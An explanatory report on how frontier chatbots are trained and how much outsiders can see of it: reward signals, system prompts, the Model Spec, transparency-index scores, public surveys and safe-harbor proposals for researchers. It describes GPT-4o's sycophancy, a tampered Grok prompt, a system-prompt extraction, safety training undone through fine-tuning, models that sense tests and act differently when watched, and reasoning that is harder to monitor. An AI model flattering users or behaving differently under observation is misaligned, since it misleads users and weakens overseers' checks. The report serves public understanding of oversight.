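# What the Public Can Know About How AI Systems Are Made, and How Outsiders Monitor the Few Companies That Make Them

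## How an AI system gets its behaviour and who controls each step

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A few companies, including these four, train the most capable of these, known as frontier models. Anyone can use the finished product and read what its developer publishes about it, but the training that produced its behaviour and its faults takes place in several steps inside the company. At each step, people make decisions and leave records of them, such as datasets, files of scores or logs of changes. What the public can know about a model depends largely on which of those records the company releases.

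### Training and programming

Engineers write the code that builds and trains a chatbot, but they don't program its answers directly. Some of the code defines a neural network, which consists of simulated neurons joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and the weights start out random. The rest of the code trains the network. It feeds the network some text, compares the network's prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network predicts text well, and the weights determine its behaviour. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and a modern model has trillions of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

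A programmer can fix a fault in ordinary software by finding and rewriting the line of code that causes it, but an AI model has no such line. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company had to work out which changes to the training might have caused the flattery.

People often summarise this as "grown, not built". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* similarly contrasts a plant with a bridge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that developers use a variety of methods, but mostly to harness an intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. The plant comparison can obscure developers' responsibility for the result. They choose the data, the rewards and the instructions, and they change those choices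 when they dislike what comes out.

### Data and pretraining

Training starts from a very large collection of text. The developer decides which sources to include, what to filter out and how much of each kind to use. Pretraining is the long run in which the model learns to predict this text. Engineers track it with a single number, the loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over a long text.

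The developer also decides when a training run begins and whether it stops. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January to raise its safety and security standards first. The company is also reworking its pretraining data to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely the model behaves as its makers intend. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs hold to comparable standards.

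The records of this step are the dataset, the filtering code, the loss curve and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders usually see little of them. OpenAI made an exception on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published its internal loss measurements. He wrote that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examines the measurements. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. The fitted line steepens in February, nine months before the public got the numbers. Outsiders still cannot repeat the measurement, because the test text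 comes from OpenAI's own codebase.

### Post-training

A newly pretrained model continues text, and developers train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training code adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

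The signals stand for different wishes. OpenAI mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written principles and whether users like the answer. In the simplest picture the overall rating is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …,

where each *r* is the score from one signal and each *w* is the importance that the developer gives it. Add a signal, or change one *w*, and the finished model behaves differently.

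Post-training also changes what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026 by publishing the loss curves of successive Claude models. He argued that large-scale reinforcement learning can raise a model's ability a good deal while its pretraining loss stays where it was. ITHome, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gave his comparison of OpenAI's models, with ability scored on an index that Anthropic uses internally:

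| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but scored below both o1 and o3, so someone who knew everything about the models' pretraining would still have ranked them wrongly.

Employees of the developer choose the example answers, the signals and the weighting. Their choices leave detailed records. OpenAI, for example, counts signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue or modify a run, according to *How we measure alignment*. Almost none of this material is public. Even the 2025 account, unusually frank for a company document, names some of the reward signals but not their weights.

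### Behaviour documents

Some developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude that it calls a constitution. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override its hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. The rule against abuse is only a default that users can change, so the model will generally mock a user who asks it to.

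OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process in which anyone at the company may propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders can see the record of this step better than that of any other, because the whole text is public and the company announces revisions. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update of 18 August that dealt with teenage users and questions based on false premises, among other things.

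OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out the training recipe. The company usually writes the text for behaviour up to three months ahead, and it gives several reasons why its models fall short: training may lag behind a revision or teach the wrong thing by accident, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the right answers in training for reasons that cause it to behave wrongly in other situations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) publicly presented a set of test scenarios that OpenAI built to track the gap between the Model Spec and its models' behaviour.

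### System prompts and monitoring in use

The system prompt is written instructions that the company places before a user's conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An employee can change the model's behaviour without any training by editing this text, and the model's next answers follow the new version. The record is a file with a history of edits, and companies decide whether to show it. OpenAI has promised in the Model Spec never to use such messages in its own products to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. Users who cannot read the prompt have to trust that OpenAI keeps this promise.

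After release, the developer monitors what the model does. OpenAI says that it cannot test a model in every possible environment, so it combines fixed tests with observation of real use. The two can give different results. In one OpenAI study, models prone to reasoning about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Only the company can make such comparisons across its own traffic, and it decides what to look for and what to report to outsiders.

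### Two changes in the spring of 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI attributes this to post-training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This added a term to the sum above, so the existing terms counted for relatively less. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings in particular can favour agreeable answers.

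The automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the user data and later called that the wrong decision. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it started to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

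The public noticed the flattery at once but could not see its cause. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes had said too little. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, and that he compared that text with the prompt after the rollback to look for the cause. But OpenAI attributed the flattery mainly to the reward signals, which users could not inspect. The flattery also broke a clear published rule. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune that the Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy.

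Changing Grok's behaviour took only an edit to its system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, according to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The added instruction called for a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. BetaNews reported in *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* that an employee had made the change without the usual code review. xAI did not name the employee. The company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for another episode in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

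xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can read them and comment on changes. That opened up the step at which this failure happened. It would have done little for a user puzzled by GPT-4o.

OpenAI did not say how many people made its launch decision, so the two cases do not show how small the group responsible can be, although one person was enough in the Grok case. In both cases, almost everything the public knows about the cause comes from the company that made the mistake.

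### What developers do not know about their own models

A developer can read every weight in its model and every activation, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from these numbers, but have only partly succeeded so far. They first hoped to find one neuron per concept, but did not. In 2023 they had some success in matching concepts to combinations of neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams then mapped the same model and got different results, and a combination that seemed to represent "God" turned out to respond to vaguely religious or even unrelated text.

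The leading teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of its models, but had shifted substantially over the past year toward work likely to help safety within 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith and colleagues.

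Newer interpretability tools have produced useful findings. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilding works, the description must have carried information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although its answers never mentioned one. The researchers checked these cases by independent means. Such checks are necessary because several standard methods yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

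Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that networks are much more orderly inside than the field had believed. In preliminary work on Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, he estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron-level units have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, judged this an important update but thought the excitement about it was excessive. Knowing the main function of most units would still not explain how trillions of weights combine to produce a particular answer.

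Developers have an easier source of insight in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which they read for signs of trouble, but this source is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

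The public lacks two kinds of facts about a model. The first are facts the company knows but hasn't disclosed, such as the weights on GPT-4o's reward signals, the name of the employee who edited Grok's prompt, and, until OpenAI described them, the doubts of GPT-4o's testers. An outsider with full access to the company's files could learn these quickly. The second are facts nobody knows, such as exactly how the new rewards led to flattery inside the network, or what a model will do in a situation unlike any its developer has tried. Access would let more researchers work on these questions, which may help in time, but it would directly show an outside monitor only where the company's own knowledge stops and whether its public assurances go further.

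## What people believe about how AI works

Most Americans have a mistaken picture of what a chatbot does when it answers a question. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults, weighting the sample to match the national population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The institute released the full dataset with its report, *Americans have mixed views of AI and an appetite for regulation*. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) uses that dataset to study beliefs about the technology itself.

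### The Searchlight survey

The pollsters asked what an AI is actually doing when it responds to a prompt, and offered four answers:

| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% |

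Guessing the next words is the correct answer. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing it and 44% choosing the database. The margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample but wider for regular users, because there are fewer of them. If they are the roughly 30% of respondents who used chatbots at least sometimes, their margin is nearly 6 points (3.2/√0.3), so the survey could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

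Most respondents cannot have guessed blindly, even though the 28% score is only slightly above the 25% that blind guessing among four answers would produce. Blind guesses would have been spread evenly over the four answers, and only 6% of the sample picked the human writer, so at most about 24% of respondents guessed blindly. At least 39% of respondents therefore had some reason to pick the database, even if it merely sounded plausible.

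People knew more about training. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly said the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for writing and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. So at least 11% of the sample knew that a model learns from text but gave a wrong account of how it answers. Many of them probably think the model stores the text and searches it.

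Generation Z respondents were the most likely to answer this question correctly, and older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules. College graduates and frequent users also did better. Age and use are hard to separate, because 66% of Americans under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). The belief that a human writes the replies was about equally common across demographic groups.

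Only 51% knew that an AI "hallucination" is something the system has made up. 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know the right meaning (49% compared with 52%).

### What people say without a list of answers

The four shares in the table add up to 100%, so there is no separate category for people who had never thought about the matter. Multiple-choice questions are good for comparing groups and, if pollsters repeat the wording, for tracking change. They show little about how firmly people hold a belief or whether they would have come up with it themselves.

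Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025, *From tools to thieves*) instead asked nearly 12,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups, none of which was a script. Only 9% of people compared AI to a search engine and another 5% to a library or similar store of knowledge, while 10% compared it to a tool such as a calculator and 10% to a brain. This suggests that many people who pick the database from a list would not have mentioned one unprompted. It does not refute Searchlight's 45%, because the researchers asked about AI in general and told people that accuracy was not the point.

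Some of the metaphors were rather good. One participant compared AI to a dog in training, where "you show it how to do something and reward it for doing good things". This is similar to how chatbots are post-trained, a step that Searchlight's correct answer leaves out.

Smaller studies suggest where such pictures come from. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) found in focus groups that people build their explanations by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying the chatbot out and comparing it to familiar objects. In interviews for *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), participants drew what happens when a chatbot helps to book a hotel. Those who had tried ChatGPT pictured it as a go-between that passes the request to the travel site Expedia and returns a link.

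Many AI products now look up information. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that "just next-token prediction" is a misconception too. The phrase describes how developers train the underlying model, but a finished product may also search the web, consult stored documents and use other programs. In one test Lin cites, giving GPT-4 retrieved material improved its factual accuracy by between 32.6% and 49.0%. The model still composes the answer word by word, so the survey's "exact answer in a database" remains wrong, but some of the 45% who chose it may have been thinking of a search they had watched a chatbot carry out.

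### What each picture implies for oversight

People's ideas about how a chatbot works probably affect what they think has gone wrong when it misbehaves and what they would ask its maker to do, though this is largely inference. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) describes several scientists who thought of ChatGPT as a search engine, but leaves to future research whether such misunderstandings affect how people check its output.

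Someone who thinks an AI follows a script would expect the company to fix a bad answer by finding and correcting the faulty line. They may also assume that somebody wrote every offensive answer on purpose, and that publishing the script would reveal who. This picture is fairly accurate for Grok's posts about "white genocide", which came from an edited system prompt, but not for GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI attributed mainly to the reward signals used in training.

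People who know more about AI can make a similar mistake by thinking of safety training as a removable filter over a neutral model. Lin gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a counterexample. Its censorship of subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests comes partly from its weights and partly from filters that the official app applies to questions and answers. The weights are public, so independent groups could reduce the refusals by training the model further or editing the weights. When a company keeps a model's weights secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the model's behaviour comes from the weights and how much from filters. An inspector who hears that a company has fixed a fault should therefore ask whether it retrained the model or added a filter.

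A model can make up a court case even if its training data covered every real one. Someone who imagines a database would instead expect errors to be missing or outdated entries, and would ask the company to fill the gaps. After lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* relied on citations that an AI had fabricated, some courts issued orders about "AI use" in general. Lin criticises these orders for not addressing the specific risk of invented sources. The database picture also leaves out conduct, such as flattering a user or urging an impulsive decision, which is not a factual error and would not be corrected by a new entry.

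Mishra suspects that belief in the database leads people to trust chatbots too much. Trust is high in Britain. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, in which between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots' accuracy at least somewhat on health, law, elections, climate change and public services. The survey asked about use, trust and attitudes but not about how people think chatbots work, so it can't be used to check Mishra's suspicion. On most topics people trusted online search more than chatbots, which would be a little odd if they took a chatbot for a search engine. The sample also leaned towards users, since about 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC in 2026.

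Many people think of AI as something like a person. Cheng and colleagues found that the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period they studied. Thinking of AI this way can lead people to blame the chatbot for its mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises 2025 work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, which found that experienced users treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices took it for the model's own autonomous act and became uneasy about AI in general.

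Even the 28% who chose the correct answer could wrongly conclude that a system that predicts words is harmless and needs little oversight. A system built on word prediction can also operate other software. According to Lin, GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored at most 0.44.

### Whether oversight needs an informed public

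These misunderstandings are an obvious argument for education. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 37% of American adults used AI to research topics that interested them, and an accompanying comment called for more education about how AI "actually works". A chatbot's user is often the only person who checks a particular answer. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reported a poll by the health research organisation KFF, which found that by May 2026, 29% of Americans were consulting AI about health at least monthly. Of those, 56% felt confident that they could tell true information from false. Only half the public is aware that AI makes things up, so some of that confidence is surely misplaced.

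Knowledge may also affect what people demand of governments. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that Americans who scored well on questions about AI called more strongly for heavily regulated development. Low scorers were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance. People who merely claimed experience, including frequent users and tech workers, tended to hold views similar to the low scorers'. The correlation may arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

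However, people fly in aircraft and take medicines without understanding either. Passengers rely on engineers and inspectors who can examine the aircraft and its maintenance records, and who answer for their mistakes. Few passengers could judge a turbine blade after a public course on aerodynamics. Likewise, someone who fully understands word prediction still cannot find out how OpenAI weighted its reward signals. Education is also slow and hard to organise. Singapore is strongly committed to AI literacy, but its programmes are fragmented across agencies, sectors and target groups, according to a working paper from the country's Institute of Policy Studies.

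The comparison with aviation has limits. Nobody can approve each of the millions of answers a chatbot gives in a day the way inspectors approve an aircraft type or an airline's maintenance, so users still need to know that a chatbot can invent things. Passengers can also reasonably rely on established aviation inspectors, while anyone proposing the same for AI has to explain who the specialists are and why the public should believe them.

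In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that polls measure trust well, because people keep relying on institutions they say they distrust. AI companies are a good example. In a CNN poll reported by WHIO, 69% of Americans trusted them little or not at all to do what is best for users, while about half of adults use chatbots.

O'Neill also doubted that transparency was a cure. Publishing more information ends secrecy, but it does not stop deception, and it can overwhelm people with material they cannot assess. She thought people place trust well when they can check what others tell them. Since most people cannot check professionals' work themselves, she wanted professionals to account for it to others with the time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it.

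This supports delegated checking, though O'Neill did not endorse audits as such. She spent much of the lectures attacking the targets and performance indicators that British governments had imposed on schools, hospitals and universities, because she thought they distorted the work they were supposed to improve. An AI audit that only ticked published documents off a list would be open to the same criticism.

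On balance, the case for delegation is stronger, provided the public can judge the checkers. To do that, people need to know that a company's choices shape a model's behaviour, what the checkers were allowed to see, who paid them and whether they could publish bad news. They don't need to know how a neural network works. Surveys of AI knowledge would be more useful for oversight if they also included questions about these things.

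### What the public asks for

In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Pew found in February 2026 that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to WHIO.

Such answers could simply reflect the misunderstandings that Searchlight found, but people who have been given some explanation first also support regulation. For its July 2025 survey, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed respondents before asking for their views, telling them, for instance, that some AI programs had broken regulations without being told to. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports overwhelming support for regulation proposals in both parties, though hearing about such faults may have raised that support.

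People also want somebody to test AI products. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 90% of respondents to a survey by Fathom, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance, wanted AI products for children verified as safe. Support for regulation weakened when it came with trade-offs. Polls that don't mention trade-offs probably overstate how much oversight people would accept.

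Many of those who want regulation doubt that the government can provide it. In Pew's February survey, 67% lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, that share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. WHIO suggests that the change of president may explain this. If so, confidence in a government AI inspector would depend partly on which party held the White House.

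## What can be checked from outside the company

Outsiders can learn about a developer's models by reading what it publishes, testing the product and, for some models, downloading the weights. The developer decides what to make available, apart from a few disclosures that recent laws require.

### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and which risks they found. Outsiders can learn from it about tests they could not have run themselves, such as those done before release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined what 13 developers had disclosed about their flagship models, in system cards and elsewhere. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Of these four, only IBM published the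 code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests.

Even a repeatable test can mislead if its questions appeared in the model's training data, because the model may have memorized the answers. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Publishing more test prompts would help outsiders repeat the tests, but would also make those prompts more likely to end up in later models' training data.

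Companies have more reason to publish good results than bad ones. Wan and colleagues point out that high ability scores help to sell a model, while reports of risks could encourage lawsuits. A company's admission of a fault in a system card is therefore stronger evidence than its failure to mention one. The cards can also become less informative over time. In GPT-4's card, OpenAI explained that it enforced its usage rules by using automated systems and human reviewers to detect abuse, and by warning, suspending or banning offenders. The card for o3, a later model, had much less on enforcement. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

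A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. It gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Seven of the 13 companies had published thresholds for when a risk becomes unacceptable, but companies can rewrite their frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reviewed the leading companies, gave none of them more than a C+, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The grades are a campaigning organisation's judgement, but anyone can compare the old and new wording of a published policy. Outsiders can't tell from the wording whether the company follows the policy.

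### Behaviour documents and system prompts

Behaviour documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec let outsiders compare a model's answers with what its maker intended. For example, a former employee pointed out that GPT-4o's flattery broke a published rule. A published system prompt is more specific, but readers have to trust that the company is using that version. Neither kind of document shows how the company trained the model.

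Companies are fairly open about how their models are meant to behave. Wan and colleagues scored them on four questions about the behaviour a company permits and forbids, the style of response it wants, its system prompt, and whether users can see the text a model generates while reasoning. On average, the companies earned 67% of the points. A company gets the system prompt point for disclosing the default prompt of one product, so it can keep its other products' prompts secret and still earn the point. xAI, which began publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" episode, earned three of the four points but had one of the two lowest scores overall.

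### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Those overall scores come from an index that university researchers have produced since 2023. The December 2025 edition was still current when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026. That edition has 100 yes-or-no questions: 34 about the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. A company gets a point for each question on which it discloses enough. All points count equally, so publishing terms of use, which every company does, earns as much as publishing the results of risk tests.

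Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or supply more information, and scores rose by almost ten points on average. Seven companies had written their own initial reports, while the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, from public material. The companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high, partly because they used the reports to release information they had never published. The score therefore depends partly on a company's willingness to take part. It also measures only disclosure, so it doesn't show whether a company's models are safe.

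The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The table shows the percentage of available points that some of the companies earned on five of the index's subjects, followed by their total scores.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
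| Size and content of training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| How much and for what people use the model | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 25 |
| Computing power | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 100 | 26 |
| Risks | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 32 |
| Intended behaviour | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 67 |
| Total score out of 100 | 46 | 41 | 35 | 14 | 95 | 41 |

Companies disclosed least about training data. Eight of the 13 earned no points for describing its size and content, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. The companies also disclosed little about computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. None gave detailed usage figures for its flagship model.

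The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. That drop overstates the real decline, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made several others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which scored badly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used, though it still gave the type. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the Stanford research centre CRFM, reports that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. IBM and Writer became more open. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, which suggests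 that a company's openness depends a great deal on its own choices.

### Testing the product

Anyone with an account can send a model inputs and read its outputs, in the public product or through the developer interface, which lets other software use the model. This is called black-box access, and it is often all that outsiders get. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article on Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that a developer interface was the most common way to release notable models in 2025.

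Testing has a great advantage over reading documents because the outsider chooses the questions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that independent researchers had found in released systems. For instance, some safeguards worked poorly in languages with little text online, and some researchers undid a model's safety training through its developer's customisation service.

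Competitors can also test each other. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes a 2025 exchange in which Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse. A company is fairly credible when it reports that a rival's model is better than its own. But both companies had agreed to the exchange, and an independent critic can't count on getting a company's agreement.

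A test can show that a model has a fault, but not that it has none. It also reveals little about causes, such as whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers often want to compare a model with the version that existed before its safety training, or to see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, but companies rarely allow this. A company may also change or withdraw a model during a study, making the work impossible to repeat. Outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally.

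### Bans, lawsuits and the safe harbor proposal

To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which usually breaks the company's rules. The terms of service allow the company to close the researcher's account or take legal action.

Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Because of this threat, some researchers who kept their accounts waited to see what happened to others before starting, chose milder tests or shared their findings only with close contacts. Companies ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes.

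"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asked companies to commit to a "safe harbor" with two parts. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits if they worked in good faith and followed agreed rules for reporting flaws. The technical part would protect their accounts from suspension. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, the paper suggested that companies let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide whose accounts to authorise, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research at the time.

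The idea came from computer security. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. US copyright rules also allow some research on protected systems, but *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, calls these allowances limited.

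In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue over it, to waive some restrictive terms, and to support researchers against third-party claims. The waiver might prevent account bans, but HackerOne's announcement does not explicitly include this protection. The safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. HackerOne listed Anthropic among its customers but did not name any AI developer that had adopted the safe harbor.

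Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed programs that give outside researchers free use of their models, and added a question to the index about each company's policy on legal action against good-faith testers. Researchers now have a ready-made text to ask companies to sign, but there is not yet much evidence that the most important companies have signed it.

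### Downloadable weights

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, which makes testing easier. Researchers can run the model on their own computers, without an account that the company could close. They can also keep the same version for as long as they like, examine its internal activity, and alter the model. Independent groups reduced DeepSeek-R1's political censorship by altering the model.

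The weights, however, come without the training data, the versions the company rejected, its unpublished test results or the discussions in which employees decided the model was safe enough to release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Leaving it out is a choice, since a Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

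In the transparency index, the five companies that released their flagship models' weights averaged 50 points, while the other eight averaged 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference, since the other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code that others could use to train its model.

Using the weights also takes expertise and, for the largest models, a lot of expensive hardware. Even developers' own interpretability teams can explain only part of what a model's weights do.

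The most capable models are closed, meaning that their developers withhold the weights. In one September 2026 ranking that Mozilla cites, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months. Researchers can therefore study models nearly as capable as the best, and may find weaknesses common to the whole technology. But they can't use an open model to find out how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra or whether Anthropic ignored a warning about Claude.

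### Why publishing everything is not the remedy

Companies give several reasons for not publishing all of this material. Google told the index researchers that details of its training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful material where the company would collect it. It also argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions more generally, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

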